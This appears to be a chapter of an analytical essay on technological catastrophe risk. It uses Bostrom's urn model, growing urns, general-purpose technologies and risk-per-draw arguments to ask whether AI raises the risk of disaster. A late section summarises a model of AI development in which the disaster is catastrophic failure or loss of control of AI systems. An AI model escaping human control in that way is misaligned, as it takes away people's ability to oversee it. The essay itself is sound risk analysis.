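Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining pieces of DNA from different sources, also opened a space, and bacteria that make human insulin are one find within it. Where this space begins is less clear. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, trace biotechnology to an understanding of the genetic code, followed by several inventions, first enzymes that cut DNA at a particular sequence, then a way to sort the fragments, and then recombinant DNA. Other economists treat recombinant DNA as the whole technology, so the same history could contain one opening or three.

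We can tell an opening from a find by asking what people could reach afterwards that they could not reach before. No amount of work on chemical explosives would have led to an atomic bomb, so fission was an opening. A second type of reactor mostly makes a few similar reactors easier to design, so it is a find. The difference is one of degree, because almost every find brings something else within reach.

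### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things just within reach the "adjacent possible". In *Kauffman's Law* (2004), he defines it for chemistry as the set of new molecules that can be made from those that exist now, and suggests that technology also advances into an adjacent possible. *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) gives an example from evolution. Swim bladders, which help fish to float, were in the adjacent possible once lungfish existed, but not before multicelled organisms did.

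Kauffman (2019), in *Innovation and The Evolution of the Economic Web*, guesses that people had a few thousand goods and services 50,000 years ago, and that New York alone now has over a billion. New goods create openings for others that complement or replace them. On this view, drawing a ball from the urn adds new balls to it.

Kauffman (2013) argues in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* that nobody can list the adjacent possible in advance. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its uses have no definite number and no natural order, so Kauffman concludes that no algorithm could list them all. He makes the same argument about both the economy and living things. *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* argues that we cannot assign probabilities to outcomes we are unable to name. We can assign them to the outcomes of 10,000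 coin tosses because we know every possible outcome beforehand.

This is a good argument against trying to list every ball in the urn, but it does not rule out estimating the hazard. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire without listing everything that might start one, but it does so using records of many similar houses. If each new design space is unlike the ones before it, we have much less reason to expect the old rate of disaster to continue.

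### Lists of general-purpose technologies

Economists' lists of general-purpose technologies are the closest thing to a register of design spaces that have been opened. Bekar and colleagues define these as technologies, or closely related groups of them, that are widely used across the economy, keep improving and lead to a cascade of further inventions. Electricity, for example, helped make the computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible.

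Lists of such technologies are short. According to Bekar and colleagues, some scholars recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution: steam, electricity and, with more doubt, information technology. Others find a handful in every period. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, lists 24, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Fourteen date from the late eighteenth century or later.

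Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asks why the book's list of general-purpose technologies includes ships but not screws, and the wheel but not the pulley, the lever or the ball bearing. Bekar and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurred and that these technologies rarely have a definite starting date. The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but economists can argue about when.

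A more serious problem for the urn model is that the lists select for wide economic use, so they can include some of the most dangerous openings and miss others. Nuclear fission is not among the 24, although it led to the most destructive weapons anyone has built. (The economist Vernon Ruttan included nuclear energy in a list of six.) The 24 include the three-masted sailing ship, which made possible the European conquests that Bostrom compares to a black ball for the peoples of the Americas.

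### Bostrom's amended urn

Bostrom recognised that his original urn was too simple for some purposes, and suggested four changes to make it more realistic. He wanted to recommend delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but nobody can do that if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise. The changes matter here because the simple argument about AI assumes that draws are independent, meaning that once we know the hazard, knowing the colour of one ball doesn't help us predict the next.

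The first change is to give the balls textures that hint at their colours. Bostrom advises against work on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier to build a bomb. Textures make no difference if people reach in blindly, but later draws depend on earlier ones if people learn from a dangerous ball to avoid others that feel like it.

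Bostrom also imagines elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along. Draws are then no longer independent, at least if linked balls tend to have similar colours. Fission made both the uranium bomb and the plutonium bomb possible, and anyone who knew that one was dangerous had good reason to worry about the other.

The urn is also "highly tubular", because some technologies have to come before others, so the available balls depend on earlier draws. Bostrom doubts we would find a society with both jet planes and flint axes. The balls' colours could still be independent if black balls were scattered evenly along the tube, but not if they were concentrated at the far end.

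Finally, Bostrom replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors seeking money, fame and citations. Their draws can still be independent, since a hundred hands drawing at random are like one hand drawing a hundred times as fast. But a crowd makes warnings less useful. If a hundred teams feel the same suspicious ball, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of pulling it out anyway, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

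### A map of the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats technological development as essentially random. He wants to go further than feeling the balls for texture, and proposes that researchers map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. The map would resemble the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows what players must invent before they can build something else.

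Ćirković compares the map to the one in a car mechanic's head. A mechanic knows what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail, without being able to describe each of the tens of thousands of parts in a car. Ćirković thinks technology suits this kind of map because engineers develop it in steps they can explain, usually by building on neighbouring technologies. Researchers could also work out which unbuilt machines are compatible with known physics. Methods already exist for combining expert surveys, patent analysis and other evidence to rank technological options, and one group has applied them to the aerospace industry.

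Ćirković considers the objection that the space is too complex to map. If nobody has predicted a technology yet, its connection with existing knowledge is probably weak and indirect. Some of the worst dangers might also come from the way a technology changes society, which is even harder to predict. He replies that people have often declared something impossible shortly before others did it. Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. He concedes that these cases do not show that the space can be mapped, but he thinks the burden of proof is on the sceptics.

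This reply does not fully answer the objection. For every failed prediction of impossibility there may be a correct one that nobody remembers. The comparison with a mechanic is also weak, because the mechanic's map describes a machine that people designed and have repaired many times. If Kauffman is right about the screwdriver, researchers cannot make a complete map, however much computing power they have.

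An incomplete map could still be useful, since people can avoid research on uranium enrichment without knowing about every other danger. But a very detailed map would itself be dangerous. In the world of easy nukes, marking "battery, metal and glass" as a black ball would show readers how to make the bomb, and the mapmakers would have had to draw the ball to label it. A safer map would mark whole regions as dangerous without giving the exact reasons, although it might not keep many researchers out.

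### An urn that grows

The growing urn that Bellina and colleagues use is a mathematical version of the adjacent possible. It comes from *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014). In this "urn with triggering", colours stand for different ideas, not for danger. Whenever someone draws a ball, they put it back with extra copies of itself, because people tend to return to ideas they know. If nobody has drawn that colour before, they also add balls of entirely new colours.

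Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. We put each drawn ball back with two extra copies, and the first time we draw a colour, we also add one ball in each of two colours not yet in the urn. If we draw red first, the urn then has three red balls, one blue, one green and one yellow, so the chance that the next draw gives a colour we haven't drawn before is 3 in 6. If we draw red again, we add two more red balls and the chance falls to 3 in 8. If we draw blue instead, we add two more blue balls and one ball in each of two further colours, and the chance is 4 in 10.

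To find the long-run pattern, let *ρ* be the number of extra copies and *ν* + 1 the number of new colours added. Each time we draw a new colour, the number of undrawn colours falls by one and rises by *ν* + 1, for a net gain of *ν*. After *n* draws that have produced *D* different colours, there are therefore about *νD* undrawn colours. If repeats have become much more common than new colours, the urn holds about *ρn* balls in all. The chance of a new colour is then roughly

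(*ν*/*ρ*) × (*D*/*n*)

A 1 per cent increase in the number of draws therefore raises the number of different colours by about *ν*/*ρ* per cent, so the number of colours grows in proportion to *n*ᵇ, where *b* = *ν*/*ρ*. In the example, *ν* is 1 and *ρ* is 2, so *b* is 0.5.

Tria, Loreto and Servedio (2018) show in *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* that the number of different colours drawn keeps growing, but ever more slowly, when *ρ* is larger than *ν*. When *ν* is larger, a steady share of draws produces new colours. If no new colours are ever added to the urn, the count levels off as the undrawn colours run out.

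The 2014 paper tested the model on words in books, songs that people played online, tags on websites and edits to Wikipedia pages. In all four, new items became rarer as the record grew. For a large collection of texts, *b* was about 0.45. None of these is a record of technology, and finding a new song is much easier than opening a field of physics, so we should treat *b* = 0.5 as an illustration.

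Suppose there have been a million draws so far, with another 10,000 each year. If *b* is 0.5 and the constant of proportionality is 1, a million draws correspond to 1,000 colours. Then suppose AI raises the number of draws to 100,000 a year.

| Period | New colours without AI | New colours with AI | AI multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5.0 | 48.8 | 9.8 |
| First ten years | 48.8 | 414 | 8.5 |
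| First hundred years | 414 | 2,317 | 5.6 |

In the first year, the AI multiplier for new colours is almost the same as for draws, because even 100,000 draws are few compared with the million already made. The slowdown becomes noticeable only as the new draws come to outnumber the old ones. At this pace, the multiplier would take many centuries to approach its limit, the square root of ten (about 3.2). So even if discoveries get rarer as the record grows, this would hardly weaken the argument about AI over the next few years.

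The model does weaken the argument in another way. *Twitter as an innovation process with damping effect* notes that sequences from this urn are not exchangeable in general, so their probability depends on their order. In the small example, the chance of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 3/6 × 1/8, or 1 in 32, while the chance of drawing red, blue and then red is 1/2 × 1/6 × 3/10, or 1 in 40. Laplace's rule could still apply to black balls if every new colour had the same chance of being black, regardless of what brought it into the urn, but Bostrom's elastic bands are a reason to doubt that.

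### Discoveries and years

So far, the urn model has measured time only in draws. The gold-rush model of Bellina and colleagues adds calendar time, on the assumption that each new discovery attracts more people to the search. Suppose that 100 researchers each make one discovery a year and that every ten discoveries attract one new researcher. There are 110 researchers the next year and 121 the year after. The number of discoveries made each year therefore grows by 10 per cent a year, although each researcher still makes only one.

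Patent and publication records are consistent with the idea that discoveries attract new people. In 1.4 million European patents from 1980 to 2020, about 1.33 new inventors appeared for every new combination of technology codes. In seven million papers in mathematics, physics and astronomy, about 0.89 new authors appeared for every new combination of keywords. But such a correlation could also arise if more people produce more combinations, without the discoveries attracting anyone.

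In the simplest version of the model, the yearly growth rate is the number of discoveries per researcher multiplied by the number of researchers each discovery attracts. If AI made everyone ten times as productive, it would raise both the starting level and the growth rate tenfold, so growth of 5 per cent a year would become 50 per cent. The AI multiplier would then rise with time instead of falling. With continuous compounding, it would be about 13 in the first year and about 230 over ten years.

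That forecast depends on newcomers continuing to arrive at the same rate per discovery. People take years to train, and there are too few of them to sustain growth of 50 per cent a year for long. AI agents need no such training, so a company could add them as fast as it could pay for the computing power. The records are little help here because they come from decades when output per researcher hardly changed.

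Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a more explosive model, named after the theory of the adjacent possible. It typically produces a long period of little change, followed by a sudden rise towards infinity at a finite date. No real process can reach infinity, so the model must fail before then. If AI sped up the whole process tenfold, it would mainly bring the explosion forward. The AI multiplier would be modest during the quiet period and enormous once the faster version had taken off.

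### Whether AI fills spaces or opens them

A new combination of codes or keywords does not necessarily open a new design space. It may, for example, come from fitting an existing sensor to an existing pump. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, came closer to separating new combinations from new design spaces. They counted both the technology codes that examiners use to describe what is new in an invention and the combinations of those codes, using American patents from 1790 to 2010.

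The numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew together until about 1870. After that, new codes became much rarer, while about 60 per cent of patents continued to introduce a new combination. There were about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century and only about 161,000 by the time of the study. Ten times as many patents would open about ten times as many new design spaces if a new space is a new combination, but might open hardly any if it is a new code.

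This is some evidence that people can fill known spaces for a very long time without opening new ones. AI may strengthen this pattern, since scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics. One reason to expect this is that systems like AlphaEvolve need a way to score each candidate, which is easiest in a field where people already know what a good design looks like. In a newly opened space, people may not yet know what to measure.

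But a code for a new kind of hinge counts as much as one for recombinant DNA. The computer, the laser and biotechnology all appeared while new codes were rare, so the slowdown in codes does not show that major new design spaces opened less often. The data also end too early to include today's AI.

One way AI could open new design spaces is by combining ideas from different fields. The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs, and no human expert knows more than a few of the fields involved. An AI system that has read about all of them could notice that a method from one field solves a problem in a distant one. As with Jones's recipes, most combinations would be useless, but AI could also help reject those.

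AI may also be a newly opened design space. It has many uses, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, so it fits the definition of a general-purpose technology well. Bekar and colleagues observe that computers helped make biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics possible, and that these fields now affect one another's development. AI could do the same for several fields at once. More narrowly, Bellina and colleagues mention that heavy investment in AI could draw researchers into a few areas and expand the adjacent possible unevenly.

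If people would have opened one design space in a decade without AI, and AI itself counts as a second, the AI multiplier for that decade is two. AI has the same weight in this count as any other new space, even if it leads to thousands of times as many designs. At present, AI probably multiplies finds more than openings, because there is plenty of evidence that it multiplies finds and only suggestive arguments that it multiplies openings. But so few spaces open in any decade that one or two more would change the multiplier greatly.

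### Clustered hazards and short records

The distinction between filling a design space and opening a new one matters because dangerous designs are likely to cluster. The designs in a space share the discovery that made them possible, and often materials and skills. In Bostrom's world of easy nukes, if one arrangement of battery, metal and glass worked, many similar ones probably would too. Most spaces that have nothing to do with releasing large amounts of energy would contain no such bombs.

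Suppose one design space in 100 is dangerous, a tenth of the designs in a dangerous space are black balls, and other spaces have none. On average, one design in 1,000 is a black ball. Researchers would normally try 50 designs in one new space. With AI, they can try 500, either all in one new space or 50 in each of ten.

| Search | Designs tried | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, one space | 50 | 1.0% |
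| With AI, the same space | 500 | 1.0% |
| With AI, ten spaces | 500 | 9.5% |

The AI multiplier for designs is ten in both cases with AI, but the danger rises only when AI opens more spaces. If a space is dangerous, fifty designs will almost certainly include a black ball, so trying 450 more makes little difference. But if black balls were very rare even in dangerous spaces, say one design in 10,000, trying ten times as many designs in the same space would raise the danger almost tenfold.

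Clustering also limits what we can learn from a safe record. In the original example, after 50 safe designs from one space, the chance that the next design from that space is black falls to about 1 in 190,000, but the chance for the first design from an unexplored space is still 1 in 1,000. A laboratory with a long safe history could therefore face a hazard about 190 times as high when it moved into a new field.

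Discoveries tend to cluster in time as well. Tria and colleagues found that edits to related Wikipedia pages, and plays of songs by the same writer, came closer together than they would in a random order. *Waves of novelties in the expansion into the adjacent possible* points out that the simple urn cannot produce waves in which newer ideas overtake older ones, because the first colours continue to be drawn most often. If technology behaves similarly, several dangerous designs might arrive within a few years of one another, after a long period with none.

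Too few design spaces have been opened to estimate the hazard per space from the openings alone. Suppose that all 24 technologies in *Economic Transformations* were safe, independent draws. A hazard of 5 per cent per space would still have left a 29 per cent chance of getting through all 24 without a disaster. At 95 per cent confidence, the record rules out only hazards above about 12 per cent. With three past cases, the limit is 63 per cent.

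Twenty-four safe cases are too few for us to choose between starting assumptions, so the estimate for the next space depends mostly on which one we use. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 26, or 3.8 per cent. Davidson's method, with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 per space, gives 1 in 324, or 0.3 per cent.

Even 24 is too high, because many of the technologies on the list depend on one another. Railways and iron steamships both used the steam engine, and cars and aeroplanes both used the internal combustion engine. If these links reduced the list to 15 independent cases, the highest hazard compatible with the record would rise from about 12 to 18 per cent.

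## Whether the hazard per draw stays the same

The record of new design spaces is too short to show a trend in their hazard. The records of papers and patents are much longer, but they contain no black balls, so we cannot measure a trend in their hazard either. We can still learn something by comparing the units.

### Two units cannot both be steady

Suppose that each invention takes 100 papers and has a 1 per cent chance of being a black ball. For simplicity, each paper belongs to one invention, and an invention is dangerous if any of its papers is. The hazard per paper is then about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose researchers start writing 2,000 papers for each invention. If inventions are as dangerous as before, the hazard per paper falls to about 1 in 200,000, but if papers are as dangerous as before, the hazard per invention rises to about 18 per cent.

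To prove this in general, let *p* be the hazard per invention, *q* the hazard per paper and *R* the number of papers per invention. An invention is safe only if all its papers are safe, so

1 − *p* = (1 − *q*)^*R*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*R* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)

The right-hand side depends only on *p* and *q*, so *R* can change only if at least one of these hazards changes. The only exception that matters is when the hazard is zero in both units, because then there is no risk for AI to multiply.

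The same proof works for any two units that cover the same dangers. AI multiplies *R* by its multiplier for papers divided by its multiplier for inventions. So if AI multiplies two units by different factors, as it did for OpenAI's two measures of research effort, at most one of them can keep its old hazard. The problem existed before AI. The number of researchers has risen 20-fold since 1930 without speeding up progress, so the hazard per researcher and the hazard per year of progress cannot both have stayed steady.

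We cannot tell from the proof whether the hazard per paper or the hazard per invention stays constant, and perhaps neither does. In the example, the hazard per paper might fall only to 1 in 50,000, which would put the hazard per invention at about 4 per cent. To test this directly, we would need to know how often black balls turned up at different times. Flagged papers and secrecy orders are the nearest substitutes, but their numbers change with the reviewers' rules.

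### A unit that is steady by definition

We can keep the hazard per draw the same, however the yearly risk changes, by defining a draw as a fixed amount of accumulated risk. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent for 50 years and 0.5 per cent after that. If we add up the yearly risks and count one draw each time the total grows by 1 percentage point, a draw takes ten years at first and two years later on. If AI raised the yearly risk to 2 per cent, there would be two draws a year.

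This trick makes the second premise of the argument about AI true by definition. The first premise, that AI multiplies the draws per year, now means that AI multiplies the yearly risk, which is the argument's conclusion. The unit also fails the test that people must be able to count draws without knowing which ones are dangerous, because nobody could count draws without first measuring the risk.

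Few people would openly define a draw this way, but it is easy to do by accident, for example by letting an invention's potential for harm affect whether it counts as important. One safeguard is to write down the counting rule before seeing what AI produces.

Philosophers call a more general form of this difficulty the reference class problem. A person's chance of living to 80 depends on whether we classify them as a 50-year-old, a smoker or a marathon runner, and they may be all three. Similarly, a laboratory's next result may be a paper, a biology paper, a test of one candidate and a hundredth of an invention, and each of these classes has its own rate of disaster.

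The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, not just the view that probabilities are frequencies. He split it into two questions. The first is what the probability really is, and he answered that it is always relative to some condition. The second is which condition we should rely on when forming beliefs, and he thought this remained open.

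On Hájek's view, a draw has a hazard only once we say what kind of draw it is. The hazard given that something is a paper can differ from the hazard given that it is an invention, and both can be correct. But to forecast the effect of AI, we still have to decide which of them will stay the same in a world with far more papers per invention. Using the unit with a guaranteed hazard avoids that decision, because it groups each event with equally dangerous ones, but it doesn't help with the forecast.

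### Why the hazard drifts

The danger of a discovery depends partly on how well people can protect themselves. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the example of fire, which is much easier to live with once people have fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building codes. Protection can also lapse. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination after doctors eradicated the disease, so far fewer people are immune now than in 1970. The same easy recipe for the virus would therefore be more dangerous today than it would have been then.

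Institutions also affect what people choose to invent. Clancy, in *When Technology Goes Bad*, suggests several reasons why technology has done more good than harm so far. Most inventors want to make something they or their customers will value. Frontier research takes large teams of specialists, which makes it hard to do in secret. The people trying to prevent harm also get better tools as technology improves. Clancy worries that AI could change this by letting small groups do research that once needed many experts. If so, AI would raise the hazard per draw as well as the number of draws.

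Other changes may lower the hazard per draw. Clancy describes evidence that societies put more effort into safety as they grow richer. Drugs and medical devices have risen from about 2 per cent of American patents to over 10 per cent, and by one estimate, complying with American social regulation cost $1 trillion in 2018, up from almost nothing in 1970. Medical patents are probably safer than average, though some medical research involves dangerous viruses. If they are safer, their growing share lowers the hazard per patent.

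Discoveries that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose there have been 10,000 discoveries so far, and each possible pair has a 1-in-10-billion chance of being a black ball. If researchers make another 1,000 discoveries this year, they create about 10.5 million new pairs, with a 0.105 per cent risk of a black ball. If AI raises the number to 10,000, they create about 150 million new pairs, with a risk of 1.49 per cent. Making ten times as many discoveries raises the risk about fourteenfold, because each new discovery has more existing ones to combine with.

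We could make the hazard per draw steady again by counting each pair of discoveries as a draw, but only if nothing dangerous needed more than two ingredients. Jones's recipes can have any number of ingredients. Combinations can also protect people. A quick test and a mediocre drug might together stop an epidemic that neither could stop alone, so combinations could raise or lower the overall risk.

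Finally, the danger can depend on facts that nobody has had a reason to study. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand, whose grains have a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But if someone made a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, the magnesium would ignite through its coating. It would burn hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen, and the fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

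The inhabitants could make thousands of harmless discoveries and conclude that the hazard per draw was tiny. The hazard would jump as soon as they learned to make oxygen and sparks, which schoolchildren on Earth do safely. Nielsen once thought that the existence of such "recipes for ruin" depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. He changed his mind because their existence also depends on accidents of history, such as which diseases people's immune systems can already fight.

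As with candidate designs, the hazard depends on what people are looking for. Nielsen points out that in billions of years, chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, but someone who understood water could directly choose the ones most likely to cause trouble.

### The case for assuming a steady hazard

The best defence of assuming a steady hazard is that any other assumption would need a reason. If we have no idea whether the next thousand draws will be more or less dangerous than the last thousand, it seems reasonable to treat them as equally dangerous, even if they turn out not to be.

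If we are equally ignorant about papers and inventions, we should assume a constant hazard per unit for both. But if AI multiplies papers by ten and inventions by two, we would have to expect the yearly risk to rise both tenfold and twofold. We could give each forecast a probability of one half and expect a sixfold rise on average. This estimate is usable, but it averages two incompatible theories, and adding a third unit would change it.

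Even with a single unit, not knowing which way the hazard will drift is different from expecting it to stay the same. Suppose we think AI is equally likely to make each draw ten times as dangerous or a tenth as dangerous. The average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so the expected risk from the next draw would be about five times the old hazard. If we thought the factor was two in either direction, the expected risk would be 1.25 times the old hazard.

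A more modest defence is that a constant hazard is a good approximation over a short period. Suppose researchers make 1,000 draws a year and the hazard per draw rises by 1 per cent with every 1,000 draws. If AI makes them ten times as fast, the risk over the next year rises about 10.5-fold, close to the tenfold rise expected under a constant hazard. But over ten years the faster researchers make 100,000 draws, and by the end the hazard per draw is 2.7 times its starting value. As long as the risks are small, the total risk for the decade is about 16 times what it would have been without AI.

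The approximation therefore gets worse as the AI multiplier grows, and people who make the argument about AI usually have large multipliers in mind. It also assumes that the hazard changes smoothly, but AI could, within a year, change who makes the draws and what they work on, as it seems to have done on arXiv by adding mainly mathematics papers.

The assumption that the hazard per draw stays the same is most reasonable for a forecast of a year or two, within one field, when AI helps the same people do more of the same work. If a company used AI to double the number of routine drug tests it ran, each test would probably be about as dangerous as before. We have much less reason to assume that a paper an AI system writes for somebody who could not have done the research alone carries the same hazard as the average paper of 2020.

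### Yearly risk and total risk

Even if the hazard per draw never changed, drawing faster would not necessarily make a disaster more likely in the long run. The economist Charles Jones compares research to Russian roulette in *Life and Growth* (2016). In the model in an earlier draft (Jones 2013), each generation decides whether to do another round of research. A round usually produces an idea that makes people richer by a fixed percentage, but it has a small, fixed chance of killing them.

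Suppose people have 100 experiments to do, each with its own 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. If they do one a year, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and the total risk over the century is 9.5 per cent. If AI lets them do ten a year, the yearly risk rises to 1.0 per cent, as in the argument about AI, but they finish in a decade and the total risk is still 9.5 per cent.

The total risk does depend on when people stop. In the model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), people may eventually become so rich that a little more wealth is not worth any risk of death. Jones gives two examples with invented figures. In both, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of human extinction. If people always value a doubling of their consumption equally, they do best to use the AI for 40 years, with a total risk of about one in three. If extra consumption loses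 value faster, they might stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

Jones attaches the risk to a different unit in each of these models. In a 2010 draft, the death rate is proportional to the rate of economic growth. In the roulette model, the risk applies to each round of research, and in the later paper, from 2023, it applies to each year of using AI. These are equivalent if every year contains one round of research and the same amount of growth. But if better AI raised growth from 10 to 20 per cent a year, the yearly risk would double under the 2010 rule and stay the same under the 2023 rule. Jones was asking how much risk people should accept, so he did not need to choose between them.

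### State risk and transition risk

In the roulette model, all the danger comes from making new discoveries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call this transition risk and contrast it with state risk, which comes from living with existing technology. Nuclear weapons have involved both. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which was a danger of the test itself. The danger of nuclear war has continued every year since.

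Some people think nearly all the danger is of the second kind. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a forum post about an earlier version of the model, argues that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage. A civilization that knew how to build nuclear weapons would be quite safe if it never built any. The author admits that this argument is speculative, and it does not apply to an experiment that directly causes a disaster. Where it does hold, the number of discoveries is the wrong measure, because the danger depends on what people do with them and for how long.

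Faster progress reduces state risk, which builds up with each year spent at a given level of technology. If a level carries a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk is 4.9 per cent over 50 years but 0.5 per cent over five. Staying at that level forever would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk would eventually make disaster almost certain. In a simulation with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent today, Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that jumping ten years ahead would raise humanity's chance of long-term survival from about 65 per cent to 65.7 per cent.

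This result depends on everything speeding up together, including whatever makes people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on their own schedule. If technology grows with the square root of time, the chance of long-term survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero, because safety never catches up.

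For transition risk, the important question is whether experiments are more dangerous when people do many at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, leaving out any policy response, is

*h* = *c* × *A*^α × *v*^ζ

Here *h* is the hazard per year, *A* is the level of technology, *v* is the speed at which it rises, and *c* is a constant. The exponent α determines whether more advanced technologies are more dangerous to develop, and ζ determines how the danger changes with speed. Going ten times as fast multiplies the yearly hazard by 10^ζ but cuts the time to a tenth. When the risks are small, the table shows the effect on the total risk incurred in going from one level of technology to another.

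| Value of ζ | Yearly risk at ten times the speed | Total risk at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | a tenth |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | about a third |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |

The first row is pure state risk, and the row for ζ = 1 is Jones's roulette. ζ might be below 1 if one safety measure covers every experiment in progress, and above 1 if a fixed number of inspectors have to watch more and more laboratories.

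If we count each unit of technology as one draw, the hazard per draw is *h* divided by *v*, or *c* × *A*^α × *v*^(ζ − 1). It is constant only if α is 0 and ζ is 1. The second premise of the argument about AI therefore combines two separate claims: that later draws are no more dangerous than earlier ones, and that simultaneous draws are no more dangerous than successive ones.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how to count each percentage increase in technology as one draw, as Davidson does with research effort. The hazard per draw is then constant only if α is −1. The hazard cannot be constant both per unit and per percentage increase, because a 1 per cent increase is one unit when the level of technology is 100 and ten units when it is 1,000. They add that if technology has long grown at a constant percentage rate, anyone who thinks the yearly hazard has risen must also think each percentage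 increase has become more dangerous.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high. Their main qualification, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter commentary, is that faster growth adds to transition risk if the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation". The hazard is strictly convex when each extra experiment in a year adds more danger than the one before. In that case, the safest speed is a compromise between the two kinds of risk.

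An example with invented figures illustrates the compromise. Suppose people have 100 experiments left, and the last one gives them a technology that ends the danger. Until then, they face a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Doing *n* experiments in a year adds a transition risk of 0.001 per cent times *n*².

| Experiments per year | Years needed | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
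| 10 | 10 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Going from one experiment a year to ten doubles the yearly risk but cuts the total risk to about a fifth. Going from ten to a hundred undoes that entire reduction. Without any state risk, the slowest pace in the table would be the safest. So even if we knew that AI would raise the yearly risk, we would need to know both kinds of risk and the current speed to tell whether it would raise the total.

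Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a government that gives up some consumption to make people safer. It may allow the danger to rise while people are poor and then spend heavily on safety once they are rich. During this spending, a brief acceleration can lower the total risk even if ζ is above 1. With the values from their simulation, it does so for any ζ below 5.

This condition is much weaker than the one in the version without policy, but it depends on two generous assumptions. The government has to respond in the best possible way, and a safety measure has to work equally well however many experiments are in progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that testing wastewater for new diseases meets the second assumption, while protective equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself does not. They do not regard the model as a thorough study of growth and transition risk.

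### When waiting makes each step safer

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) applies the same distinction to AI development. The disaster in the paper's model is a catastrophic failure or loss of control of an AI system, which is only one of the many things that could be in Bostrom's urn. State hazard accrues for each month that an AI system of a given capability is in use. Step hazard accrues for each unit of capability that developers add, on an index from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field.

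Step hazard would work exactly like roulette if nothing else changed. But developers in Gan's model also do safety research, which reduces both kinds of hazard at every later level. A year of it at the normal rate cuts them to about 36 per cent of what they would have been, so the same step in capability is much safer if developers take it a year later. However, slowing down also exposes them to the state hazard at each level for more months.

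In Gan's main scenario, three competing companies get from 0 to 1 in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three follow a rule limiting how much computing power they put into making AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent. Gan took several of the starting figures, including the 75 per cent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that they are not estimates of the real risk.

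The hazard per unit of capability changes even at full speed. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the index, and under his formula the last units are nine times as dangerous as the first. So in this model the hazard per draw rises as AI becomes more capable and falls as people learn more about safety.

Gan's results seem to conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, because slowing down is so much safer in Gan's scenario. The main reason is that safety research continues at a constant rate each month, however slowly the companies make AI more capable. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, safety comes from reaching a higher level of technology and wealth, so slowing down delays it. Gan also counts only the danger before AI reaches the top of the index, and leaves out any state risk after that.

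Both accounts could be right about different dangers, since AI could help scientists develop a vaccine sooner but might not help governments negotiate a treaty any faster.

### Urns that run out and urns that grow

The roulette example used a fixed urn of exactly 100 experiments, so going faster meant finishing sooner. In a growing urn, each discovery makes others possible, so people may never finish. In that case, AI adds draws instead of only bringing them forward.

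Suppose each draw has a hazard of 1 in 10,000, and people make ten draws a year without AI and a hundred with it. A fixed urn holds 1,000 balls, while a growing urn never runs out. The table shows the total risk over two periods.

| Period | Without AI | With AI, fixed urn | With AI, growing urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten years | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| First hundred years | 9.5% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

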